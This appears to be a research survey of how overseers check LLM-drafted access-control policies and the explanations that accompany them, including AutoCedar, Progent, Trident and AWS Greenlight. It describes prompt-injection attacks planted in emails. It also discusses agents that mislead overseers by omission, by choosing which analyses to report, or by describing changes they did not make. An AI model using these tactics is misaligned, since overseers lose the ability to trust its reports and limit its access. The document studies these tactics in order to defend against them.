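Longer policies have better averages partly because one badly explained rule lowers the average less. In the set of three rules, Gemini wrongly merged two that overlapped. Two rules had perfect scores, so the third must have scored 70% to bring the average to 90%. In the set of 29, a report that left out one rule and got the rest right would still average 96.6%. That average would not be reassuring if the missing rule gave contractors access to the payroll.

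The instructions to Gemini specify a "professional and authoritative" tone, suggest headings such as "Principle of Least Privilege", and require a conclusion that emphasizes how the policy protects the organisation's assets. These instructions apply regardless of what the rules permit, so a report on an over-permissive policy could still contain a confident passage about least privilege and conclude by emphasizing how the policy protects those assets.

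A report may omit some access. In one test, the researchers simulated an organisation that grants permissions file by file. Even with plenty of log entries, LANTERN's rules covered only 80% to 89% of the logged permissions. Kumar and colleagues consider this appropriate, because the rest were individual exceptions without a pattern. But an overseer may be looking for those exceptions, such as a one-off permission for an intern to open the salary files.

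*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a more careful check. A language model converts sentences from requirements documents into formal rules. A program then turns each rule back into English with a fixed template, so no model can embellish the wording, and a language model judges whether the original sentence supports the English version. The system also runs five simpler automatic checks for signs that the first model misread the sentence.

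The system had misinterpreted 31 of 714 sentences. The checks caught 26 of these errors and sent 75 sentences in all to a human reviewer, who would have had to look at only about a tenth of the material. In four of the 31 errors, the interpretation had lost a condition, and the checks missed three of those four. These numbers are tiny, but there is a plausible reason for the weakness. "Managers may pay invoices" can seem to follow from "managers may pay invoices during business hours", because every word of the first appears in the second. A lost condition also makes the midnight payments possible.

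Qwen3.8-27B had both written the rules and judged them. When Habib and colleagues used a model from another family as the judge, the checks caught 24 errors instead of 26. With both judges, the checks still missed four. A second model may have the same weaknesses as the first even when a different company trained it, or some errors may be hard for any model to detect.

The system built by Habib and colleagues can also produce a policy file that states a condition correctly but doesn't enforce it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Policy Machine, a program that enforces rules of this type but cannot check conditions. The system's ordinary output therefore keeps each condition as a comment, which the Policy Machine ignores. As a result, 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) always apply, even when their conditions are not met. Someone reading the file would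 see the right condition next to the permission and could easily assume that it is enforced. Habib and colleagues recommend a stricter output that omits these permissions and has the application check them.

### What a high overlap score can hide

PolicySummarizer calculates how much the names covered by the short expression overlap with those the policy allows, so it doesn't need a second model as judge. But the calculation counts every possible name equally, regardless of what the file contains.

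Consider a policy that lets someone read everything under `logs/` and `payroll/`, with a summary that contains only `logs/`. As in the researchers' tests, names may have up to 100 characters, with 95 choices for each. A name that starts with `logs/` has five fixed characters and up to 95 free ones. A name that starts with `payroll/` has eight fixed characters and up to 92 free ones. Three more free characters multiply the number of names by about 95³, so for every name under `payroll/` there are about 857,375 under `logs/`. The summary covers all the names under `logs/` and none of the others:

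overlap = 857,375 / (857,375 + 1) ≈ 0.999999

A threshold of 0.99 accepts this summary, and the overseer never learns that the payroll is open.

If the summary contained only `payroll/` instead, the overlap would be about 0.000001. Each summary leaves out one of the two folders, and the scores differ only because one folder has a longer name. About 99% of the counted names are exactly 100 characters long, and few real file names are that length.

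This example shows why Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1.0 for high-stakes reviews, but rounding can make an incomplete summary appear to meet even that threshold. The score for the summary without the payroll is 1.00000 to five decimal places. If a summary covered `logs/` but left out only `payroll/salaries.csv`, its score would begin with more than 180 nines after the decimal point. Most programs store fractions as floating-point numbers, which ordinarily hold only about 16 digits, so a program that stored the score this way would round it to exactly 1. Comparing the two counts as whole numbers avoids the problem.

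Near-misses were rare in the tests of PolicySummarizer, but an overseer who sees only a score of 0.999999 can't tell whether the summary omits something trivial or something important, such as access to the payroll.

### Correct results that give the wrong impression

A solver's result can answer its query correctly and completely and still lead an overseer to the wrong conclusion. For example, a musician might ask an agent to publish the lyrics of a second album, A2. The agent could add `lyrics/A2/*.txt` to the list of exceptions, or delete the denying statement and open the whole bucket. An analyzer would label either edit "more permissive". Since the musician asked for more access, the label looks right in both cases, but it doesn't show how much access the edit adds or who gets it.

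A counterexample is more specific, but it can leave out a second change, as with the shop's two discounts. If the agent adds both `lyrics/A2/*.txt` and `contracts/*`, the solver may return only a request for `lyrics/A2/.txt`, and the musician may then approve the whole edit, including the addition of `contracts/*`.

Putting a solver's result into prose can make it more misleading. A language model might write, "This change lets anyone read the lyrics for A2." That is true, but most readers would take it as a description of the whole change, when the solver established only that the change allows at least one new request. "This change opens at least one new file, for example `lyrics/A2/.txt`" would be clumsier but more accurate.

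Short status messages invite similar mistakes.

| Message | What the tool has established | What an overseer may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "No findings" | The tool found none of the problems it looks for | The policy is safe |
| "Equivalent" | The new version permits the same requests as the old one | Both versions are what the owner wants |
| "Not public" | The policy stays within AWS's limit on access by strangers | Only the owner's staff have access |
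| "More permissive" | At least one new request succeeds | The edit adds what the owner asked for |

The first message is probably the most tempting, because people usually run a checker to find out whether something is wrong. But the faulty payment policy passes all of Cedar Analysis's general checks.

A proof can also lend credibility to nearby text that it does not cover. An agent might report, "Formally verified. Managers can pay approved invoices, and only during business hours." Perhaps the analyzer proved only that nobody except managers can make payments, and the model added the rest from its own misreading of the policy. The claim about business hours is then false, but the report still presents it as verified. Nobody appears to have measured how often readers of policy reports mistake such additions for proved claims. A tool could reduce the risk by printing the exact property it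 proved and labeling everything else as the model's interpretation.

### When the agent explains its own policy

Most agents that edit a policy also write the description that the reviewer reads first. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 proposed code changes from five coding agents. It scored how well each description fitted the change, using the description's length, the types of file it mentioned and the kind of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent with the code.

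The researchers also classified 432 partly or badly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the agent claimed changes that it had not made. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it wrote only generic or unfinished text. The first two problems could mislead someone reviewing a policy, who might believe that the agent had added a business-hours limit when it had not, or might never learn about `contracts/*`.

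However, we can infer little about policies from the 1.7% figure. When the researchers compared their score with human judgement on 600 descriptions, the score detected only 55% of the clear mismatches. It also relies on signs that a policy edit may not show. An agent could change Deny to Allow in the musician's policy and describe this as "Tidy up bucket policy". The description would be short, like the change, and would mention the right kind of file, but the edit would publish every file in the bucket.

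Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the 406 badly mismatched changes, compared with 80.0% of the others. This gap may not mean that reviewers usually notice a mismatch, because GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 and reviewers accepted eight of those. Many of Copilot's changes may have been obviously unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and "work in progress" markers. Reviewers accepted 107 of the 172 mismatched changes from the other four agents, or 62%. Some of these changes may have been good despite their descriptions, so accepting them was not necessarily a mistake.

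*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits, the small steps that make up a proposed change, better than human developers did, but were worse at summarizing the change as a whole. People judging an access policy need to know what its rules permit together. An agent could accurately describe each of the two payment rules and still not mention that together they allow payments at midnight.

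An explanation can repeat a policy's errors, even when a different model wrote it, if both models used the same information. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one group of models to write policies for 228 software projects and another to write test requests for them. All the models worked from the projects' code, comments and documentation. Mostofa and colleagues warn that errors in the policies and the tests may therefore be related, and that agreement between them does not prove either correct. They had people check a sample of 390 tests.

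One of their examples is an online bookstore in which a comment in the code grants a user called Dante access to a book that belongs to William. If the comment were out of date, both groups of models might still include Dante's access, and the policy would pass its test. An explanation based on the same comment would also match, so the overseer would see a policy, a test and an explanation that agreed because all three relied on the outdated comment.

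An agent might also mislead its overseer on purpose, for example to get access that the overseer would refuse. It could do this without writing anything false, by describing the new lyrics in detail and leaving out the contracts. A check that compares each sentence of the explanation with the policy would miss the omission. To find it, the check has to go through each permission in the policy and look for it in the explanation. LANTERN's evaluation works in this direction, but it could overlook false claims that don't correspond to any rule, so a thorough check would compare in both directions.

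An access diff from a separate program is harder for the agent to manipulate, because the solver computes it from the policy rather than from the agent's description. That protection disappears if the agent can choose which queries to run or which results to pass on. An agent could truthfully report that a comparison of deletion rights found no new access, even if the policy also granted new read access that the report left out.

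### Do explanations make people accept mistakes?

Whether a misleading explanation does harm depends on how people respond to it. Research on these responses mostly concerns over-reliance, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested a language model's explanations of an AI system's predictions, written in more and less persuasive styles. People who saw only the predictions had some ability to tell which were correct, and followed those more often. People who also saw explanations followed the predictions more, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. The experiment tested persuasive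 writing, not deliberate deception, but a deceptive agent would have reason to write persuasively.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first study, 27 people solved puzzles where they worked out the missing picture in a pattern. Each person answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the AI.

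| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. Adding the explanation raised only their confidence. The engineers at Bosch showed a similar gap between how well they felt they understood and how well they performed.

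In a second study, each participant with AI help got ten picture puzzles, four of which the AI answered wrongly. People who saw a written explanation corrected only 16.2% of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. People who instead saw the AI's probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5%. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that written explanations did harm.

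In the third study, which had a different result, eighty people answered ten logic questions from the American Law School Admission Test. The AI again got four of them wrong.

| What people saw | Followed correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
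| Answer and an AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the AI's explanations helped people use its correct answers and reject its wrong ones. The participants scored higher than the AI did by itself (60%), which happened in no other group. Judging a policy is more like these questions than like the picture puzzles, since the reader has a text and can compare the reasoning with it. That makes this study the best evidence here in favor of plain-language explanations. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. (Correcting a mistake meant finding the right answer as well as rejecting the wrong one. An overseer can sometimes just reject the policy.)

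Policy explanations may be harder to judge than exam answers because they can be partly right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that partial correctness makes over-reliance on language models harder to measure. A participant in the third study had to decide whether one answer was correct, but an overseer may have an explanation with nine accurate sentences and one false one, and the accurate sentences could make the false one more believable.

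### Explanations that make checking cheaper

One reply to these findings is that people accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort, so an explanation that makes checking easier should help. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that partly support this. Explanations could make people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, but people relied less on wrong advice when checking was more worthwhile. When the answers came from language models, explanations increased reliance, while links to sources helped people reject wrong answers. The logic questions also fit this account if the written reasoning made flaws easier to find in them than in the picture puzzles.

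By this reasoning, an explanation of a policy should give the overseer something to check. For the payment policy, a model might write either of these:

- "Managers can pay approved invoices during business hours, with additional flexibility on the company network."
- "On the company network, managers can pay any invoice at any time (rule 2). For example, a manager can pay an unapproved invoice there at midnight."

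The first explanation is vague enough to be true. The second identifies a rule the overseer can read and a request the engine can test. If the model had misread the rule, the test would show it within seconds.

Habib and colleagues measured how much reading their system could save. Each warning about a rule included a short reason and the sentences the rule came from, two or three on average. In a test with 120 deliberately broadened rules, checking every warning would have meant rereading 15.7% of the sentences. For 81% of the errors the system found, the reason named both the wrong resource and the right one. Habib and colleagues counted sentences and did not time reviewers, so the saving in practice may be smaller.

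People may not like the designs that help them most. *Is That Clear?* reviews some experiments with designs that encouraged participants to deliberate before accepting advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but participants rated them lower. A company that chose explanations by asking overseers which they preferred might therefore pick the one that leads to more mistakes.

Links and examples also help people check only what an explanation includes, not what it leaves out. If an agent writes "Managers can pay approved invoices during business hours" and links to the first payment rule, the overseer can confirm at once that the rule matches the sentence, and has no reason to read the second rule. The same experiments found that both explanations and sources could make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, but here the overseer needs to ask whether managers can pay invoices in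 any other circumstances.

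## Which decisions should be left to the person?

A solver can find out whether managers can pay invoices in any other circumstances, but only the owner can decide whether they should be able to. Several recent systems therefore have a language model draft the policy, a solver check it, and a person answer the questions that neither can. The systems differ in what they ask the person and how often.

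### Approving the requirements first

In AutoCedar, a reviewer approves small statements of what the requirements mean before the policy exists. A model then has to write a Cedar policy that fits those statements. The reviewer can be a person or another model.

The main example in *AutoCedar* is a musician who shares a new album through a web app. The requirements have six sentences. One introduces the album, one tells the app to refuse anything the others don't describe, and four become statements about requests (simplified here):

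| Requirement | Statement |
|---|---|
| Band members may download any track | `resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)` |
| The producer may also download any track | `principal.isProducer` |
| Nobody may download a track under embargo | `!resource.underEmbargo` |
| Fans may stream a track once it is released | `principal.isFan && resource.isReleased` |

The reviewer first approves the schema, which lists the things and attributes that rules can mention, such as albums, bands and whether a track is under embargo. The reviewer then checks a map of how the sentences fit together. The sentence about the producer could grant a separate right to download, or it could restrict downloads to a producer who belongs to the band. The word "also" suggests a separate right. The embargo limits everyone, including the producer. Finally, the reviewer approves or rejects each statement, shown in plain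 English beside the sentence it came from.

AutoCedar then computes lower and upper bounds on access, called floors and ceilings. For downloads, they are:

```
floor 1:  member of the album's band, track not under embargo
floor 2:  producer, track not under embargo
ceiling:  floor 1 or floor 2
```

If *P* is the set of downloads that the finished policy allows, the solver has to prove that

floor 1 ⊆ *P*, floor 2 ⊆ *P*, and *P* ⊆ ceiling.

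In this example, the instruction to refuse everything else makes the two floors together equal the ceiling, so the policy must allow exactly these downloads. Without such an instruction, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say whether the list of permitted downloads is complete. If it isn't, the embargo becomes the only ceiling, and the policy may allow or refuse a fan's download of a track not under embargo.

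The model's first policy for the album passed all seven checks: three floors, two ceilings, and two tests that the policy never produces an error. To demonstrate a failure, the researchers deleted the embargo rule by hand. The solver then found that a producer from outside the band could download an embargoed track, and AutoCedar generated an instruction to tighten the policy. AutoCedar fixes the floors and ceilings before the model starts writing, so the model can't pass by changing them.

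This method should work well for the midnight payments. The reviewer would have to decide whether the business-hours limit applies to every payment or only to payments from outside the company network. A finance director could answer that without knowing how two Cedar rules combine. If the limit applied to every payment, AutoCedar would include it in each floor and the ceiling, and the faulty policy would fail.

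### The wrong kind of band member

A mistake in the schema can pass every later check. Suppose the schema gives each user a role, and the statement about band members becomes `principal.role == "band member"`. A drummer in any band on the app could then download the album. The floor and ceiling would contain the same mistake, so the policy would match them and the solver would find no counterexample. A reviewer has to notice the problem in the schema. The plain-English version may not help, since "the user is a band member" could mean a member of any band or of the band whose album it is.

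In the researchers' run, the model avoided this mistake by looking up the band that made the album, but it wrote a looser statement for the producer. `principal.isProducer` is true of anyone marked as a producer, so if the app also hosts other musicians' albums, their producers can download this one. Another model, acting as the reviewer, approved the statement, and the finished policy passed every check.

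The researchers use this statement to show how a correction works. If a reviewer decides that only this album's producer should qualify, AutoCedar sends that one sentence back to the model, adds a producer to each album's data, and keeps the other approvals. This saves a lot of rereading, but someone has to object to the statement first.

AutoCedar also sets floors and ceilings only for actions that the requirements mention. If an app's existing schema included deleting tracks and the model wrote a rule letting fans delete them, no check would reject the rule. The musician's instruction to refuse everything else would not help, because here it applies only to downloading and streaming. An extra ceiling that forbids all unmentioned actions would close this gap.

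### Nineteen policies that passed

To measure how well AutoCedar captures intentions, the researchers prepared 200 English requirements, each with a correct "gold" policy that a program had compiled from a structured specification. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the gold policy in 178 cases (89.0%). GPT-6-Luna, the model AutoCedar used, matched the gold policy in 132 cases (66.0%) when it wrote policies directly.

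Three of AutoCedar's other 22 runs did not finish. The remaining 19 produced policies that passed all their checks but were wrong, because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In 16 runs, a floor required access that the gold policy denies. In two, a ceiling prohibited access that the gold policy allows, and one run had both errors. So in 17 runs the checks forced the policy to be too permissive and would have rejected the correct one.

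Writing a policy to fit a fixed target was much easier. When the researchers supplied the floors and ceilings for 221 other tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each produced a passing policy for every task, in fewer than three attempts on average. A person's time is therefore better spent on the target than on the Cedar code.

Accuracy in everyday use may be lower than 89.0%. The requirements were more explicit than real documents usually are, and the researchers supplied a correct schema, so mistakes like the one about band members could not occur. In another test, AutoCedar wrote its own schemas from real requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and health records. Its schemas could express 270 of 316 test requests, and its policies gave the correct decision for 268 of those. With direct generation, the schemas could express 253 requests, and the policies gave the correct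 decision for only 109.

These results do not show what a human reviewer contributes. A model reviewed the album example, and the researchers do not report who or what reviewed the 200 cases. They state that they have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human review. Fourteen people compared excerpts from AutoCedar's policies with excerpts from directly generated ones, and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. But they judged finished policies, and the researchers did not test whether a person would catch the wrong kind of band member in the album example.

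### Asking only about new access

Some policies have to change while an agent works, because the agent learns what it needs from the emails and files it reads. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that requests approval only when a change adds access.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list calls for summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One of those emails contains a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted by an attacker, in this case to forward the inbox to an outside address. As the agent works, a language model proposes changes to the agent's policy, and a solver sorts them.

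| Proposed change | Solver's result | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages | Expansion | Needs approval |
| Allow Slack messages only to the user's own account | Narrowing | Progent applies it |
| Allow sending email, as the attacker wants | Expansion | Needs approval, which the approver can refuse |

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

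*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and an expansion otherwise. A change that removes ninety permissions and adds one therefore needs approval. Between approvals, the policies form a sequence that can only shrink or stay the same:

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

This holds even if the attacker completely fools the model that proposes the changes.

The guarantee depends on the starting policy, though. A model writes *P*₀ from the user's request, and in most of the researchers' tests Progent accepted it without review. If *P*₀ already lets the agent email anyone, the attacker doesn't need the policy expanded. Narrowing the policy can also do harm if an attacker tricks the model into removing a tool the task requires.

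Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so they conclude that approvals place little burden on users. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival system, is less encouraging. It reports that Progent made between 1.06 and 1.62 approval requests per attacked run on AgentDojo, across four models. If 6% of policy changes were expansions there too, an average run would need roughly 18 to 27 changes, which seems like a lot for these tasks. The two teams mostly used different models and may have counted differently. Either way, users are more likely to notice how often the agent interrupts them than what share of its policy changes caused the interruptions.

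### The approver in the experiments

Shi and colleagues compared several ways of handling expansions.

| Setting on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| The first policy stays fixed | 2.5% |
| Progent approves every change | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

For the bottom row, the researchers assumed a security-conscious user rather than testing human participants. This user would never let an agent send money to just anyone and would refuse to add an attacker's address to a list of recipients. The 0% therefore shows what careful approval could achieve and doesn't measure how ordinary users would behave.

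The approver's decisions made little difference on AgentDojo, where nearly all attacks failed even if the approver accepted every change. They mattered more on ReplanInject, a benchmark by *Trident*'s developers in which most tasks depend on the document that contains the attack. When the developers approved every change, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded, depending on the model. They estimated that between 5.8% and 11.9% would still succeed against an ideal user who refuses any request that names the attacker's target, such as the attacker's bank account, because no request named the target before those attacks went through. For example, a request to allow payments in general need not mention any account. The approver therefore has to consider everything that the new permission covers, which people found hard in the robot experiments.

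### Limits that an approval cannot exceed

Trident gives some decisions to an administrator, which reduces the damage a mistaken approval can do. The administrator writes a root policy in advance, and neither the agent nor the user can override it. For each task, a model writes a narrower policy from the user's request, without reading emails or files that an attacker might have written.

In Trident's example, a company's root policy lets agents pay up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file. A user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's invoice, and the policy for this task allows one payment.

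| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay the caterer's account on file | Trident allows it |
| Pay a new account named in the email | Trident refuses without asking the user |
| Make a second payment to the account on file, for minor damage | Trident asks the user |

If the user approves the second payment, the approval covers that exact payment once. A user who expects several such payments can instead request an amendment in ordinary words. A model drafts the new rule, a checker verifies that it stays within the root policy, and Trident installs it after the user confirms it. The amendment expires when the task ends. The checker does not check whether the draft matches the user's request, so the user has to judge that.

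Trident's developers also simulated the users who approve requests. On ReplanInject, at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded against a user who approved everything, and none succeeded against a user who refused every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users would presumably fall between the two. When a user who approved everything had told the agent to do what an email said, the rate rose to between 13.9% and 27.8%. In that case, nothing in the request separates the sender's legitimate wishes from the attacker's, and only the user can tell which actions make sense.

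### From English to enforced rules

Commercial products now offer a similar division of work. AgentCore's conversion of English rules into Cedar became generally available in March, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced. Whether the rules are right depends largely on the English, and AWS gives examples of wording to avoid:

| Wording to avoid | AWS's correction |
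|---|---|
| "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" | Specify an amount, such as less than $10,000 |
| "Allow when A or B and C" | Add brackets to show which parts belong together |
| "Allow users with scope admin:write to update coverage" | Add that the insurance policy must be active and cover liability or collision |

A careful reader can see that "reasonable" is vague. A solver could help when missing brackets make a rule ambiguous. Suppose a shop allows refunds "when the customer is Gold or the amount is under $100 and a manager has approved". The two readings differ only on whether a Gold customer needs a manager's approval. The tool could describe a refund to a Gold customer without that approval and ask the shop owner whether it should succeed, which would be much easier to answer than a question about brackets.

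The sentence about updating coverage is neither vague nor ambiguous. The service could convert it perfectly, and the gateway could enforce it without error. The sentence is wrong only if its author had two more conditions in mind, and no one could tell that from the sentence or the Cedar code.

AWS has taken this approach further with Greenlight, which it released as a preview in December 2026. In a Chinese press release, *亚马逊云科技推出Amazon Greenlight 让企业真正信任AI Agent*, AWS promises that agents will always stay within set boundaries, so companies can let them work autonomously. According to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, a language model drafts the rules from sources such as a company's manuals, security standards and records of what its agents have done. Before the rules take effect, a solver checks every order in which an agent could call its tools for a sequence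 that breaks a rule, which ordinary Cedar analysis cannot do.

The analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that mathematics can prove that a company's rules are consistent, but not that they are the right rules. He noted that many companies keep their policies in folders, in the memories of a few long-serving employees, or in unwritten exceptions. Drafting rules from past behavior is also risky. If an agent has been reading payroll files for months because an old policy was too broad, a model may treat that access as required.

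A correct rule can also rely on incorrect data. According to Dickson, Greenlight's analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so it does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling either.

Applied to the payment policy, the distinction between enforcing a rule and choosing it divides the work like this:

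| A solver can settle | A person has to settle |
|---|---|
| Whether any payment is possible outside business hours | Whether the limit should also apply on the company network |
| Whether an agent's edit allows any new payment | Whether the finance team needs the new payment |
| Whether only people marked as managers can pay | Whether the staff directory marks the right people |

Some instructions cannot be turned into precise rules without changing what they ask for. The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda told CBINEWS that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but that an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it. A company could let the agent give small refunds by itself and have a person decide the rest.

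### Tired approvers

According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, most organisations have people check each step that an agent takes. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argued at Greenlight's launch that small errors add up over long tasks. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. (The exact figure is nearer 37%, if the mistakes are independent.)

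A reviewer who correctly approves or rejects 99% of policy changes has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 changes. If a solver can safely handle 94 of them and the reviewer sees only six, the chance falls to about 6%. This is the best argument for systems like Progent, although it assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on those six changes as on the full 100.

That assumption may underestimate the benefit. Bellamkonda told CBINEWS that people who approve every action start to miss things over time, and Trident's developers wanted few approval requests for the same reason. Watson (2026) likewise argues in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* that permission review fails at the scale at which agents work. The concern is reasonable, but neither Progent nor Trident has been tested with real approvers.

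The mix of requests matters as well as their number. On ReplanInject, Trident made about one request per attacked run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of these requests showed the attacker's action. A user who approved everything without reading would be right more than nine times in ten, and would have little reason to start reading. But asking less often reduces the number of tasks completed. With no limit on approvals, Trident completed 54.2% to 74.2% of the attacked tasks, depending on the model. The range fell to 48.1% to 59.2% when its developers counted only the runs that needed at most one approval.

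A person using AutoCedar could have to answer far more questions than with either system. The health-records requirements in its tests had 368 sentences, and a sentence that applies to several actions needs a separate statement for each. Each statement may be easy to judge, but a reviewer could have hundreds to check, along with the schema. A company might reasonably have a model review the routine statements and a person review the schema, the limits that apply to everyone, and any sentence with two plausible readings. This carries a risk, because the producer's statement would probably have looked routine.

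### Approvals that add up

Approvals that are each sensible can combine to give an agent access that the overseer would have refused. Suppose the overseer lets an agent read the payroll folder for a report, and later lets it email an outside accountant about an invoice. The agent can then send the payroll to the accountant.

An access diff between Tuesday's policy and Wednesday's would show only the permission to send email. Comparing Wednesday's policy with the last version the overseer reviewed in full would show both new permissions together, although the overseer would still have to notice the connection. Expiring permissions also help. In Trident, a one-time approval leaves no permission behind, so the overseer's earlier decisions are less likely to combine with later ones.

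Greenlight addresses the problem more directly. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that it looks for combinations of access that could let an agent take an unintended action. A general warning about an agent that can read private files and send email would be useful, but many agents need both abilities. Before automated reasoning can prove that payroll data stays inside the company, someone has to state that it should.

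### Intentions that nobody stated

Bellamkonda also asked what Greenlight does when an agent attempts something that nobody has written a rule about. Denying by default works well for unfamiliar tools, but it does not help when an existing permission covers a case its author never considered. The musician who published the songs in `mp3s/A1/` had not thought about subfolders, so AutoCedar had no sentence about them to translate. Progent had no later expansion to report because `demo.mp3` was public from the start.

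A tool could prompt the musician to think about subfolders by asking about a specific file. A model might propose two readings of "publish the songs in A1", one with subfolders and one without, and a solver could find a file that only the broader reading makes public. The musician would see `mp3s/A1/x/y.mp3` and decide whether strangers should be able to play it. The solver can find such a file for any two readings that differ, but a person or a model has to think of both readings first.
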